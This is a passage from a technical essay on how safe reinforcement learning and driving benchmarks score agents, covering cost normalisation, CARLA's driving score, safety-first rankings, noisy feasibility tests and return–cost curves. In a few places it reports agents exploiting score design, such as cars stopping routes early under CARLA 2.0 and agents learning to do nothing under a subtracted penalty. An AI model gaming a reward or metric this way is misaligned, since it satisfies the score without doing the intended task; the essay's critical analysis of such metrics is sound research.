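Dividing an agent's cost by a baseline's can also make a change for the worse look like an improvement. When Zhao and colleagues replaced fixed hazards with "ghosts", which move towards the robot, TRPO's raw cost rose for every type of robot. They report that most of the safe algorithms learned safer behaviour with ghosts, based on costs divided by TRPO's. If an agent's cost rose from 10 to 15 while TRPO's rose from 20 to 60, the agent's normalised cost would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, even though it had 50 per cent more unsafe steps. The normalised costs show that the safe algorithms coped better with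 ghosts than TRPO did, but the raw costs are needed to tell whether they became safer in absolute terms.

### Averaging across tasks

When designers do set a limit, they can divide each cost by it, so that any value above 1 is a violation. That number has a clear meaning for a single task, but an average of several such numbers doesn't. Suppose an agent has a normalised cost of 0.1 on nine tasks and 5 on a tenth. Its average is

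(9 × 0.1 + 5) / 10 = 0.59

which is well below 1 and looks safe. With a limit of 25, the agent has 2.5 unsafe steps per episode on nine tasks and 125 on the tenth. An agent with a normalised cost of 0.9 on all ten tasks meets every limit, but its average of 0.9 looks worse. The unused allowance on the easy tasks offsets the violation on the hard one, in the same way as very safe responses offset harmful ones in the example of Peng and colleagues.

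Ji and colleagues say that all their safe algorithms kept average costs within the cost limit on the tasks where a robot has to obey a speed limit. TRPO-Lagrangian's normalised cost, where 1 is the cost limit, averaged 0.98 over the six tasks. On the humanoid robot, however, it was 2.38, or about 60 unsafe steps when the limit is 25. The average stayed below 1 because the costs on the other five tasks were between 0.15 and 1.01.

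The problem is similar in offline safe reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from a fixed set of recorded episodes and doesn't try out actions of its own. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* follows the standard test for this field, on a benchmark called DSRL. The return is normalised as

(R − R_min) / (R_max − R_min)

where R_min and R_max are the lowest and highest returns among the recorded episodes. This formula gives the same result after any change of units or any constant added to all the returns, so it doesn't have the weakness of the plain ratio. It still makes the score depend on the recordings. R_max comes from the highest-earning episode, however unsafe, so a single reckless recording can lower every agent's score on that task.

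The paper's own method, RCDT, has an average normalised cost of 0.95 on the 17 Safety Gym tasks in DSRL, which the paper counts as safe because it is below 1. But RCDT's cost exceeds 1 on four of the tasks, at 1.62, 1.78, 2.14 and 2.46. Very low costs on other tasks, such as 0.01 on Walker2d and 0.08 on HalfCheetah, keep the average below 1.

Even the figure for a single task is an average, because the test uses three cost limits, which are 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gym. An agent with a cost of 34 under all three limits has normalised costs of 1.70, 0.85 and 0.43, which average 0.99. The agent therefore passes, although its cost is 70 per cent above the strictest limit. In effect, the agent has to meet a limit of 34.3, which is not one of the three.

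A few very bad results can also dominate an average. Two other methods in the same comparison, FISOR and CDT, have average costs of 3.81 and 1.09. This makes FISOR look far less safe, even though it is within the limit on 11 of the 17 tasks and CDT on only 9. Four circling tasks, with costs between 10 and 18 times the limit, account for 87 per cent of FISOR's total. On most of the others its cost is close to zero. The average would mislead someone who needs a policy for one of those other tasks, but someone who doesn't know which task will come up has good reason to worry about a cost of 18 times the limit.

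Zhao and colleagues' results show the same thing across types of robot. On average over four test settings, Lagrangian methods were the safest group, followed by methods based on CPO and then by methods that correct each action before the robot carries it out. On the four-legged Ant, the action-correcting methods failed to learn safe behavior. But on robot arms they did well on both return and safety, while the Lagrangian methods struggled to earn any return, so the overall order would mislead a designer choosing a method for an arm.

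### CARLA's driving score

Autonomous driving has a widely used score that multiplies instead of adding. CARLA is an open driving simulator, and its Leaderboard ranks driving systems by how well they complete routes through simulated towns. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1* defines the main metric, called the driving score, for each route as

driving score = route completion × infraction penalty

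CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* multiplies route completion by an infraction penalty. Route completion is the percentage of the route that the car covers. The infraction penalty starts at 1 and falls as the car hits things or breaks traffic rules. A car that never moves scores zero, however safe it is, so the score doesn't rank idle agents above useful ones.

The two versions differ in how they calculate the penalty. Koran, Sinodinos and colleagues (2026), in *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets*, give both formulas. In version 2.0, every infraction multiplies the score by a factor of at most 1:

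penalty = p_1^(n_1) × p_2^(n_2) × …

Here n_1 is the number of infractions of the first type and p_1 is the factor for that type. Suppose the factor for a collision with another vehicle is 0.60, and a car would have five such collisions, spread evenly, over a full route. If it finishes the route, its score is 100 × 0.60^5 = 7.8. If it stops after 39 per cent of the route, it has had 0.39 × 5 = 1.95 collisions on average, and its score is about 39 × 0.60^1.95 = 14.4, nearly twice as high.

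This happens because each extra kilometre adds a fixed amount of route completion but multiplies everything earned so far by a number below 1. For this car, the score peaks at 39 per cent of the route. A car that drives better should stop later, and one with fewer than about two collisions per route should finish. CARLA attributes the early-stopping strategy to the "exponential nature of the infraction score", and reports that participants looked for the best moment to stop instead of trying to complete the route.

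Leaderboard 2.1 replaced the penalty with

penalty = 1 / (1 + c_1 n_1 + c_2 n_2 + …)

where a higher coefficient c means a more serious infraction. Koran and colleagues list coefficients of 1.0 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.70 for a vehicle and 0.60 for a static object. The car with five vehicle collisions now scores 100 / (1 + 0.70 × 5) = 22.2 if it finishes and 39 / (1 + 0.70 × 1.95) = 16.5 if it stops after 39 per cent. If collisions come at a steady rate, driving further always raises the score under this formula.

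Stopping early can still raise the score when the danger is in one place. For example, suppose a car has covered 90 per cent of a route without an infraction and is certain to hit another vehicle if it continues. It scores 90 if it stops and 100 / 1.70 = 58.8 if it finishes. This incentive is much less perverse than the old one, since most passengers would also want the car to stop.

The new formula also trades route completion against safety. A car that finishes the route but hits a pedestrian scores 100 / 2 = 50, the same as a car that stops halfway without hitting anyone. Each additional collision lowers the score by less than the previous one. On a completed route, the first vehicle collision lowers the score by 41 points and the fifth by only 4.

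The ranking therefore favours cars whose collisions all happen on the same route. Suppose two cars each complete five routes and have five vehicle collisions in total. One car has a single collision on every route and averages 58.8. The other has all five on one route and averages (4 × 100 + 22.2) / 5 = 84.4. The old product, with a factor of 0.60 per collision, also favoured the second car, by 81.6 to 60. People outside the car suffer five collisions in both cases, although a passenger may prefer the second car because four of its five journeys are collision-free.

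### Driving scores against collision rates

Koran and colleagues tested several versions of a driving model called TransFuser++ on 20 long routes and scored them with the 2.1 formula. They had trained a separate network to estimate collision risk from video, and gave its output to the driving model as a warning signal. There were two types of signal, a noisy one and one trained to peak at the moment of danger. They averaged the results over three runs.

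| Driving model | Route completion | Collisions per km | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 39.29 | 1.647 | 0.182 | 4.442 |
| Trained further, no signal | 38.61 | 1.730 | 0.183 | 4.380 |
| Trained further, noisy signal | 36.18 | 1.871 | 0.187 | 4.440 |
| Trained further, sharp signal | 41.89 | 1.609 | **0.217** | **5.069** |
| Trained from scratch, sharp signal | **46.41** | **1.583** | 0.199 | 4.881 |

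The original model and the one with the noisy signal have practically the same driving score, but the original covers more of each route and has fewer collisions per kilometre. The model with the noisy signal scores slightly higher than the one without a signal, although it is worse on both of those measures. Koran and colleagues describe the noisy-signal model's performance as worse, so they don't follow the driving score in this case. The differences between the three scores are small enough to be due to chance.

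The penalty counts infractions per route, so a car that covers less distance has fewer chances to commit them. This may also explain part of the gap between the last two rows. The model trained from scratch drove furthest and had the fewest collisions per kilometre, but it came second. Koran and colleagues attribute this to infractions other than collisions. The model also drove 7 per cent further than the winner, which by itself would add infractions and lower the penalty term.

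The table also shows why a relative improvement in a product should be broken down into its parts. Koran and colleagues report that the sharp signal raised the driving score by 14 per cent, but that is 0.63 points on a scale of 100, and collisions per kilometre fell by only 2 per cent. The gain in driving score was statistically significant in a route-by-route comparison of the models, but a reader who saw only the 14 per cent might expect a much larger drop in collisions.

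Multiplying the published averages doesn't give the driving score either. For the original model, the average route completion times the average infraction penalty is 39.29 × 0.182 = 7.2, but the driving score is 4.4. The results differ because CARLA multiplies the two parts for each route before averaging, and cars tend to collect more infractions on routes where they get farther.

### Route length and the normalised driving score

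A score that multiplies penalties depends heavily on the length of the test. The table shows the score of a car that always completes its route and has one vehicle collision per kilometre, counting fractions of a collision as before. The route lengths are typical of three sets of CARLA routes.

| Route length | Version 2.0, factor 0.60 | Version 2.1, coefficient 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 km | 92.6 | 90.5 |
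| 1.5 km | 46.5 | 48.8 |
| 12.4 km | 0.2 | 10.3 |

The same quality of driving scores high on the shortest routes and low on the longest. In version 2.1, the score still falls with route length, but less steeply. Real results follow this pattern, with TransFuser++ scoring 84.21 on routes of about 150 metres and 4.44 on the long ones. Length explains only part of that gap, because many of the short routes are in towns the model saw in training.

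Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz (2025), in *PlanT 2.0*, therefore use the normalised driving score, which Zimmerlin and colleagues proposed, for the long routes. They explain that with a constant rate of infractions, the official score may fall as the car completes more of the route. The normalised score is designed to avoid this. One way to do so is to base the penalty on infractions per kilometre instead of per route. A car with one collision per kilometre and a factor of 0.60 would then have a penalty of 0.60 on a route of any length, so its score would rise in proportion to the distance it covered.

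On the long routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues' planning model, PlanT 2.0, had a normalised driving score of 28.6 and completed 90.6 per cent of the distance on average. The rule-based expert it learned from scored 61.55 and completed 92.35 per cent. Almost all of the gap in score therefore comes from infractions, which route completion alone would not show. Gerstenecker and colleagues kept the official driving score for shorter routes, where it is less distorted.

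Measuring infractions per kilometre removes the reward for stopping early, but it gives a kilometre of empty road the same weight as a kilometre of busy junctions. A car that stops before the hardest part of a route can therefore still have a lower rate than one that attempts it.

### Products in training and in mixed scores

The multiplicative form can also be used as a training signal. CaRL (2025), a driving agent trained by reinforcement learning, earns reward mainly for completing its route. Serious infractions end the episode, and milder ones multiply the reward for progress by a factor below 1. A multiplied reward can shrink towards zero but can't become negative, so a car that breaks a minor rule while moving still earns at least as much as one that stands still. Subtracting a penalty can make the reward negative, which is one reason PPOCost's agents in the Doom tasks learned to do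 nothing.

On a set of medium-length routes, Gerstenecker and colleagues report a driving score of 64 and a route completion of 82 per cent for CaRL, compared with 74.7 and 98.8 for PlanT 2.0. Dividing the score by route completion gives about 0.78 for CaRL and 0.76 for PlanT 2.0. This is a rough estimate of the average penalty, for the reason given above, but it suggests that PlanT 2.0 leads because it completes more of its routes, and that infractions reduce both agents' scores by a similar proportion.

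NAVSIM, a benchmark that tests planned manoeuvres against recorded real-world traffic, takes a weighted average of scores for progress, comfort and keeping enough time to avoid a collision. It then multiplies this average by factors for causing a collision and for leaving the drivable area. A plan that causes a collision with another vehicle therefore scores zero, whatever its other scores. Within the average, a higher score on one quality can offset a lower score on another.

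The average again gives some credit for doing nothing. Suppose the three parts have equal weight and a car stands still where it is safe and comfortable to do so. It scores 0 for progress and 1 for each of the other two parts, for a total of 0.67, whereas CARLA's product would give it zero. A car that makes full progress comfortably and never collides, but leaves too little time to avoid a collision, also scores 0.67. Which car should rank higher depends on the weights, so NAVSIM's designers still had to decide how much progress, comfort and time to collision should count relative to each other.

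## Ranking by safety first and return second

Ratios, averages and driving scores all let extra progress make up for extra harm at some rate. In a safety-first ranking, no amount of return can make up for exceeding the cost limit. Every feasible policy, meaning one within the limit, ranks above every infeasible one, and the feasible policies are ordered by return. The definition leaves the infeasible policies unordered, but a natural addition is to rank them from lowest cost to highest.

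With a limit of 25, the five robots rank B, E, C, D, A. B has the highest return of the four feasible robots, and A comes last although it earns more than any of them. The order depends heavily on the limit:

| Cost limit d | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 25 | B, E, C, D, A |
| 20 | E, C, D, B, A |
| 10 | C, D, E, B, A |
| 2 | D, C, E, B, A |

When the limit falls from 25 to 20, B drops from first place to fourth, below a robot that never moves.

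### Safety Gym's protocol and later versions

Ray and colleagues use this rule in Safety Gym's evaluation protocol, which records the return, cost and cost rate of each training run. Any agent that exceeds the cost limit ranks below every agent that meets it. If two agents meet the limit after equally long training, one ranks higher only if it dominates the other on return and cost rate.

The protocol therefore doesn't always rank feasible agents. Suppose B's cost fell steadily from 60 to 24 during training, for a cost rate of 0.042, and E's cost rate was 0.030. B has the higher return, but E was safer during training, so neither dominates the other.

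Ray and colleagues prefer the cost rate to total cost because it can be compared between runs of different lengths. It also shows whether the average training episode met the limit. B's rate corresponds to 42 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode, so its average training episode exceeded the limit. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that a run whose cost varies wildly can have the same rate as a steady one, and that a very long run can have a low rate despite a bad start.

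To compare algorithms across tasks, researchers who rank by safety first calculate each task's excess over the cost limit before averaging. A task with a cost under the limit, such as 5, contributes zero, so it can't offset a violation in another task, as it could if they averaged cost divided by the limit. On Safety Gym's 18 tasks, both Lagrangian methods rank above CPO if their small average excesses are treated as noise and counted as zero, although CPO earned far more return. Neither Lagrangian method dominates the other, because TRPO-Lagrangian had both the higher return and the higher cost rate.

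In *SafeDreamer*, Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023) bring the protocol closer to a full ranking. Between two agents that meet the limit, the one with consistently higher return is better. If their returns are similar, the better agent is the one whose cost fell faster during training.

Using speed to rank agents with "similar" returns can leave no best agent. Suppose returns within 1 point count as similar, and agents X, Y and Z have returns of 22, 22.8 and 23.6. If X's cost fell fastest and Z's slowest, X beats Y and Y beats Z on speed, but Z beats X on return. Using speed only for exact ties would avoid this cycle, but exact ties almost never occur.

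In offline safe reinforcement learning, researchers often apply the rule in how they format their tables. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, call safety "the primary performance criterion". They print safe results in bold and colour the safe result with the highest return blue. Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, do the same and print unsafe results in grey.

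These tables include real cases like the idle robot. For one driving task, Koirala and colleagues report that a method called CPQ had a normalised return of −0.08 and a cost of 0.07 times the limit. Another method, CDT, had a return of 0.87 and a cost of 1.10 times the limit. CPQ's result is in bold and CDT's is not, although CPQ had a lower return than any episode in the recorded data.

### Three claims behind the rule

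The case for a safety-first ranking rests on three claims:

- A safety requirement takes the form of a limit on cost.
- Below the limit, reducing cost further gains nothing.
- Above the limit, no amount of return makes up for the excess.

To test them, suppose cost is the number of minor injuries a fleet of warehouse robots causes in a year, and the limit is 25.

Ray and colleagues support stating safety as a limit by pointing to engineering practice, where making a system safe means keeping it away from hazardous conditions. A limit suits a crane, which has a load it can't safely exceed. But a limit of 25 injuries is somebody's decision, because nothing physical changes between the 25th injury and the 26th.

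Researchers also choose the cost limits in benchmarks. For tasks from Safety Gym and its successor, Ray and colleagues used a limit of 25, Keswani and colleagues 10 and Huang and colleagues 2. Among the five robots, these limits would put B, C and D first, respectively. Huang and colleagues chose 2 because a limit of zero would have made their algorithm too cautious. It plans with a learned model that predicts a little cost even in completely safe states.

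The claim that reducing cost further below the limit gains nothing is plainly false when cost counts injuries. A fleet with a return of 24.1 and 24 injuries would rank above one with a return of 24 and 2 injuries, even though 22 more people would be hurt for an extra 0.1 of return. The claim is more plausible when cost measures how close a system comes to danger, as with the load on a crane.

Ray and colleagues rely on this claim when they compare trained agents, but it conflicts with their defence of the cost rate. They argue that a measure of safety during training should include all costs, even those below the limit, because equal total costs typically mean equal risk. If that is true during training, an unsafe step should still matter after training.

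The claim that no return can make up for an excess is the most persuasive of the three when the cost is injuries. Many people would say that a company shouldn't exceed a permitted number of injuries just because the extra work was profitable. But the claim also applies to an average of 25.1 injuries a year, which is one extra injury in ten years. The ranking puts avoiding that one injury above any amount of return, yet gives no weight to the first 25 each year. A robot with a return of 24 and a cost of 25.1 therefore ranks below D, which does nothing.

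An agreement can justify such a sudden change, even though the harm itself can't. If a licence or contract sets the limit at 25, an inspector who accepts 25.1 has no clear reason to refuse 25.2. Ramirez and colleagues argue that relaxing a stated limit should be a visible decision, which also supports a strict line. The ranking then shows which of the agents that passed the agreed test does the most work. It is much weaker evidence that D is a better robot than one that narrowly failed.

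### The ranking as a single number

A safety-first ranking seems to keep return and cost apart, but a single score can reproduce it:

- if C ≤ d, score = R
- if C > d, score = R_min − (C − d)

where R_min is the lowest return of any feasible policy in the comparison. Kalyanmoy Deb published this rule in 2000 for genetic algorithms, which search for good solutions by repeatedly selecting and recombining the better members of a population.

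With d = 25, R_min is 0, which is D's return. B scores 24, E scores 17, C scores 14 and D scores 0, while A scores 0 − 35 = −35. The robot with a cost of 25.1 scores −0.1, whatever its return.

The formula subtracts units of cost from units of reward, but it doesn't set an exchange rate between them, because the score of an infeasible policy only has to be below R_min and fall as cost rises. Multiplying every reward by ten, or adding a constant to every return, changes the scores but not the ranking.

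No weighted sum gives the same order, because scoring E above C requires β below 0.3 and scoring D above A requires β above 0.5. A hinge penalty with a large enough κ ranks these five robots correctly, but no fixed κ works for every set of policies.

The disagreement is therefore about giving cost a constant weight, which a single score doesn't require, because any ranking of a finite list of policies can be written as a list of scores. However, a reader can't recover the cost from a single score. B would still score 24 if its cost were 2.

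Deb's score is awkward as a training objective. It drops from 24 to −0.1 as B's cost rises from 24 to 25.1, and a learning algorithm can't build it from rewards at individual steps, because feasibility depends on an average over whole episodes. An algorithm that maximized it would switch between raising return and lowering cost, much as CRPO does.

The same rule can also choose individual actions. At each decision, the planner of Huang and colleagues simulates several hundred short action sequences and predicts the return and cost of each. If enough are safe, it favours the safe ones with the highest return. Otherwise, it favours the sequences with the lowest cost. FOCAL, the method of Keswani and colleagues, compares a set of candidate actions, 16 in one experiment. It takes the one with the highest predicted return among those it predicts to be safe. If it predicts that none is safe, it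 takes the least dangerous one.

### A mixture that ranks above both its parts

A different objection comes from expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty. In this theory, the value of a gamble is the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes, so a gamble between two options can never be better than both.

A safety-first ranking breaks this rule. Suppose a robot follows A in each episode with a probability of 40 per cent and D otherwise. Its average cost is 0.4 × 60 = 24 and its average return is 0.4 × 30 = 12. This mixture is feasible, so it ranks above both A, which is infeasible, and D, which has a return of 0.

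When an infeasible policy has a higher return than a feasible policy whose safety cost is below the limit, mixing a little of the infeasible policy into the feasible one raises the return without exceeding the limit.

The objection applies to anyone who ranks policies only by average return and average cost. If they prefer more return and less cost, and their preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, they must rank policies by a weighted sum of the two with some fixed β. This rules out both a sudden change at the limit and a hinge function of average cost.

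A defender can reply that the limit is a budget, and that dividing it unevenly is reasonable. A fleet of 100 robots, for example, might be allowed 2,500 steps in hazards in total. Running policy A on all of them would use 6,000 steps, and parking all of them would earn nothing. Running A on 40 and parking the other 60 uses 2,400 steps and earns 1,200 points. Preferring this mixture is no stranger than buying part of an order when one can't afford all of it. The return is used to choose among the options the limit allows, and the apparent paradox arises from putting both into one ranking.

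This works for worn carpet or a shared emissions quota. It is less convincing for people near the robots, because anyone near a robot running policy A faces 60 unsafe steps, however many other robots are parked. For them, the limit should apply to each episode. If every episode under A has a cost of 60, the mixture exceeds that limit in 40 per cent of episodes, so it cannot meet a requirement that allows no violations.

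Allowing a few violations brings the problem back. If 90 per cent of episodes must stay within the limit, the robot can follow A in one episode out of ten. This policy meets the requirement with a return of 3 and again ranks above both A and D.

Someone who accepts the axioms but rejects a constant penalty per unit of cost can score each episode separately and then average the scores. With R_min fixed at 0, Deb's formula gives every episode under A a score of −35 and every episode under D a score of 0. The mixture averages −14, which lies between the two. The hinge on each episode's cost also satisfies the axioms, because it too is applied to each episode before averaging.

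### Safe wins and safe tasks in CRAX

*CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026) applied the rule to a large comparison. CRAX is a set of eight simulated robot tasks, each with three difficulty levels, that runs entirely on graphics processors. The full evaluation takes two weeks on one graphics processor, compared with an estimated year for the same evaluation on Safety-Gymnasium.

They trained seven safe learning methods and unconstrained PPO for 500 million steps, with ten random seeds each, and tested the final policies over 128 episodes. They called a method safe on a task if its average cost was below 25, and counted a safe win for the safe method with the highest return. The earlier comparisons did not include FOCOPS. Like CPO, it limits how far each update can move the policy, but it is simpler to compute.

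| Method | Safe wins out of 24 | Share of tasks kept safe |
|---|---|---|
| P3O | **8** | 71% |
| FOCOPS | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | 3 | 58% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 2 | **96%** |
| PPO, unconstrained | 2 | 12% |
| PPO with PID multiplier | 1 | 79% |
| PPOCost, fixed penalty | 1 | 50% |
| Sauté RL | 1 | 25% |

P3O has the most safe wins, while PPO-Lagrangian has the same number as an algorithm that ignores cost. PPO-Lagrangian kept the largest share of tasks safe, missing only one of 24, with a cost of 25.3. That share measures safety but not return, so a robot that stood still could do very well on it. For example, PPO-Lagrangian was safe but had a return of 0.0 on the hardest version of a task where a six-legged robot has to walk while keeping four of its feet off the ground.

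A count of safe wins does not reflect how large each margin was. P3O won that same walking task with a return of 0.1, while unconstrained PPO had a return of 15.6. PPO's two wins came on tasks where its cost stayed below 25 without any constraint, so they are weak evidence about safety.

A method's number of wins also depends on which other methods are compared. If FOCOPS were removed from the published table, PPO-Lagrangian would gain three of FOCOPS's six wins and rise from 2 to 5, with no change in its own results. Comparing methods in pairs avoids this. Under the safety-first rule, with the lower cost winning if both methods are unsafe, P3O beats PPO-Lagrangian on 14 of the 24 tasks and loses on the other 10, a much closer result than their 8 wins to 2 in the full table.

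Several results are so close to the limit that they practically tie on safety. At level 1 of Point Goal, PPO-Lagrangian won with a return of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, while FOCOPS had a return of 37.2 and a cost of 25.1. In a shorter experiment with three seeds and the same settings, FOCOPS had a cost of 24.8 and would have won.

Raising the threshold to 26 when scoring the published results changes the winner on three tasks. CRPO's wins rise from 3 to 5, and its share of safe tasks rises from 58 to 79 per cent. All seven of P3O's misses were between 0.2 and 4 units over the limit. Unconstrained PPO had a cost of 1,153 when a humanoid robot had to obey a speed limit at level 1, but in the safe-task count that is one miss, the same as a cost of 25.1.

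Tomilin and colleagues also measured how much the results depend on chance. They trained every method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for the final return and cost. On average, the interval extended about 90 per cent of the mean on either side with two seeds, 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five, and it narrowed only slowly with more seeds.

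Using only a few seeds can also give false confidence. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to agree. With ten seeds, the interval was still around 30 per cent on three tasks. One was Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot has to place its feet between hazards. P3O won that task at level 1 by less than half a per cent.

Tuning changed returns much more than costs. On Point Push, Tomilin and colleagues lowered the setting that limits the size of PPO's updates from 0.3 to 0.1. PPO-Lagrangian, the PID version and P3O had returned between 25 and 34, but now returned about 81 and overtook FOCOPS, which had won the task in the main comparison. The costs of these three methods were 24.9, 25.1 and 25.9, so under the strict rule PPO-Lagrangian would win and the other two would count as unsafe.

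For PPO-Lagrangian, PID and FOCOPS, cost stayed close to the limit under most settings. A difference of a fraction of a unit of cost can therefore determine whether such a method counts as safe, and its rank among the safe methods depends on how well it was tuned.

### Testing feasibility when costs are noisy

Evaluators can only estimate an agent's cost, so if they compare the estimate directly with the limit, an agent whose true cost equals the limit has about an even chance of passing. Many agents are close to the limit because a Lagrange multiplier steers their cost towards it. In Spoor and colleagues' experiments on PointGoal1, all three multiplier methods ended above a limit of 25, two of them by about half a unit.

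Running more episodes helps less than one might expect. If robot B's cost again varies between episodes with a standard deviation of 15, its average over 128 episodes has a standard error of 1.3, and that average would still be above 25 in about 23 per cent of such tests.

A more careful test compares the limit with a range around the estimate. For a standard error s, the range runs from the measured cost minus 1.645s to the measured cost plus 1.645s:

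- if the whole range is at or below the limit, the agent is feasible
- if the whole range is above the limit, it is infeasible
- otherwise, the test is undecided

An agent exactly at the limit then has about a 5 per cent chance of being declared feasible by mistake. With 128 episodes, B would need a measured cost of 22.8 or less to pass. It would need about 1,400 episodes to have an 80 per cent chance of passing. E, whose true cost is 15, would need only about 15 episodes for the same chance if its costs vary as much as B's. Evaluators can list undecided agents separately instead of putting them in the top or bottom group.

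The range is unreliable when harm is rare and severe. Suppose a robot avoids hazards in 90 per cent of episodes and spends 300 steps inside them in each of the rest. Its average cost is 30 per episode, so it is infeasible. A test of ten episodes, the number that Huang and colleagues used, would contain no bad episode 35 per cent of the time. The measured cost would then be zero in every episode, and the robot would pass with apparent certainty. A test needs 29 episodes to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one bad episode.

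Choosing among many agents creates another bias. Suppose a team tests 20 agents that all have a true cost of 26 and the same variation as B. If the team runs 128 episodes per agent and compares each measured cost directly with the limit, four or five agents would pass by luck. If infeasible agents tend to earn higher returns, the safety-first ranking will often put one of these lucky agents first. Testing the top-ranked agent again on new episodes removes most of this bias.

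A claim about an algorithm also needs several training runs, because testing one agent for more episodes doesn't show how the algorithm's other agents would behave. Keswani and colleagues trained FOCAL three times on each task, tested each agent over 20 episodes, and report that it met the limit on every task. In CarGoal2, the average cost was 0.65 times the limit, with a standard deviation of 1.10 across the three runs. Costs can't be negative, so these figures are possible only if one agent had a cost of about 1.9 times the limit and the other two had almost no cost. Reporting how many runs met the limit, along with the average, would have shown that one of the three agents was unsafe.

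Designers can make the test easier to pass by training to a stricter limit than the required one. With a limit of 25, an agent with a true cost of 24 would need about 1,400 episodes for an 80 per cent chance of passing. An agent with a true cost of 22 would need about 155, but would give up any return that the extra two units of cost would have allowed.

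## Reporting return and cost as a pair

A safety-first ranking of the five robots changes with the cost limit, and the limit in a published benchmark is rarely the one a reader needs. Researchers can let readers choose the limit by reporting return and cost separately at several limits.

### Comparing methods by their curves

To draw a return–cost curve for a method, researchers train it once at each of several cost limits, then plot each trained agent's return against its cost. Spoor and colleagues drew such curves from 25 fixed multipliers. If the agent takes the limit as an input, as Sauté RL's agents can, one training run may be enough for the whole curve.

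Suppose two methods, X and Y, give these results at limits of 10, 25 and 50. Bold marks the higher return.

| Cost limit | X: return / cost | Y: return / cost |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | **13** / 8 | 10 / 10 |
| 25 | 19 / 22 | **22** / 24 |
| 50 | 22 / 45 | **29** / 50 |

If straight lines join each method's points, the two curves cross at a cost of 19. X's curve is higher below that cost, and Y's is higher above it. X is therefore the better choice for someone who can accept a cost of 10, and Y for someone who can accept 25.

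The straight lines assume that a robot can switch policies between episodes. If that isn't acceptable, the comparison should use the best single policy within each limit, and X then has the higher return up to a cost of 24. The horizontal axis should show the cost measured in testing, because an agent trained for a limit of 25 may have a cost of 30 in testing. A gap between the curves is weak evidence unless it is larger than the differences between training runs.

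### DSRL's three limits

DSRL, the benchmark for agents that learn from recorded episodes, already tests every algorithm at three cost limits. For *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023) recorded episodes for 38 tasks from agents trained with many different cost limits, so the data include both cautious and reckless behavior. They then trained each algorithm for the three limits, with three random seeds, and tested it over 20 episodes.

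However, they average the normalised return and cost over the three limits, so they publish one pair of numbers per task instead of a curve. For X and Y, the average returns would be 18 and 20.3 before normalising, and the average costs would be 0.86 and 0.99 times the limit. Both methods would count as safe and Y would look better, so a reader couldn't tell that X is better at the strictest limit.

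An averaged pair also doesn't show whether a method is better or only less cautious. Liu and colleagues compare CDT, which takes a target return and a cost budget as inputs, with BC-Safe, which imitates only the recorded episodes that met the limit. They conclude that CDT generally gets a higher return while staying safe. On the 15 Safety-Gymnasium tasks in their main table, CDT averaged a return of 0.48 and a cost of 1.01, compared with 0.27 and 0.60 for BC-Safe. CDT exceeded the limit on nine of those tasks and BC-Safe on two. CDT's higher return may come from a better method or from incurring more cost. Researchers could find out by lowering CDT's budget until its cost matched BC-Safe's, then comparing the returns.

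Su, Peng and colleagues (2025) use the same protocol in *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, B2R, removes every recorded episode whose cost exceeds the limit, then relabels the rest so that each starts with a budget equal to the limit. With a limit of 40, an episode with a cost of 15 appears in training with a budget that falls from 40 to 25. The agent can therefore learn from very safe episodes as well as those that used the full budget.

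Su and colleagues report that B2R met the safety constraints on 35 of the 38 tasks, based on results averaged over three limits. On the Safety-Gymnasium tasks, B2R had a return of 0.42 and a cost of 0.73, compared with 0.54 and 1.06 for CDT, so neither method was better on both measures. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* also averaged over three limits in 2026. All these experiments produce enough data for a three-point curve, and publishing it would only require a longer table.

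### Hypervolume and its reference point

Hypervolume reduces a curve to one number, the area that a set of policies dominates on a plot of return against cost. That area would extend forever towards higher costs and lower returns, so whoever calculates it has to choose a reference point to bound it.

With the reference point at a cost of 50 and a return of 0, X's area consists of three rectangles. Between costs of 8 and 22, X's best available return is 13, which gives 14 × 13 = 182. The next two rectangles are 23 × 19 = 437 and 5 × 22 = 110, for a total of 729. Y's area is 14 × 10 + 26 × 22 = 712, so X wins. Other reference points give a different winner:

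| Reference cost | Reference return | Hypervolume of X | Hypervolume of Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | **729** | 712 |
| 50 | 10 | 309 | **312** |
| 100 | 0 | 1,829 | **2,162** |

All three choices are easy to defend. A robot that stands still has a return of 0, the lowest return in the comparison is 10, and a cost of 100 is somewhat higher than the worst policy's cost.

Hypervolume is also a single score, and its reference cost determines which cost limits count. With a reference return of 0, dividing the hypervolume by the reference cost gives the best available return averaged over every cost limit from 0 to the reference cost, counting zero where no policy meets the limit. For X, with a reference cost of 50, this average is 729 / 50 = 14.6. Raising the reference cost to 100 puts half the weight on limits above 50, where Y's best available return is 7 points higher than X's.

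Singh and colleagues added agents trained on a per-episode budget to their set of other agents, and hypervolume rose from 0.0249 to 0.0264. They treat this small rise as a sign that all the methods share one frontier. Adding policies to a set can never lower its hypervolume, so the rise would be poor evidence that the new method was better.

### Costs in individual episodes

Even a full curve shows only averages. The mixture of B and C described earlier dominates E on average, but it follows B, which has a cost of 24, in 53 per cent of episodes.

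The table compares the mixture with E and with a new robot, F, which spends 150 steps in hazards in one episode out of ten and avoids them in the other nine. For simplicity, B, C and E each have the same cost in every episode.

| Policy | Average cost | Episodes with cost above 20 | Average cost of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 15 | 0% | 15 |
| Mixture of B and C | 15 | 53% | 24 |
| F | 15 | 10% | 150 |

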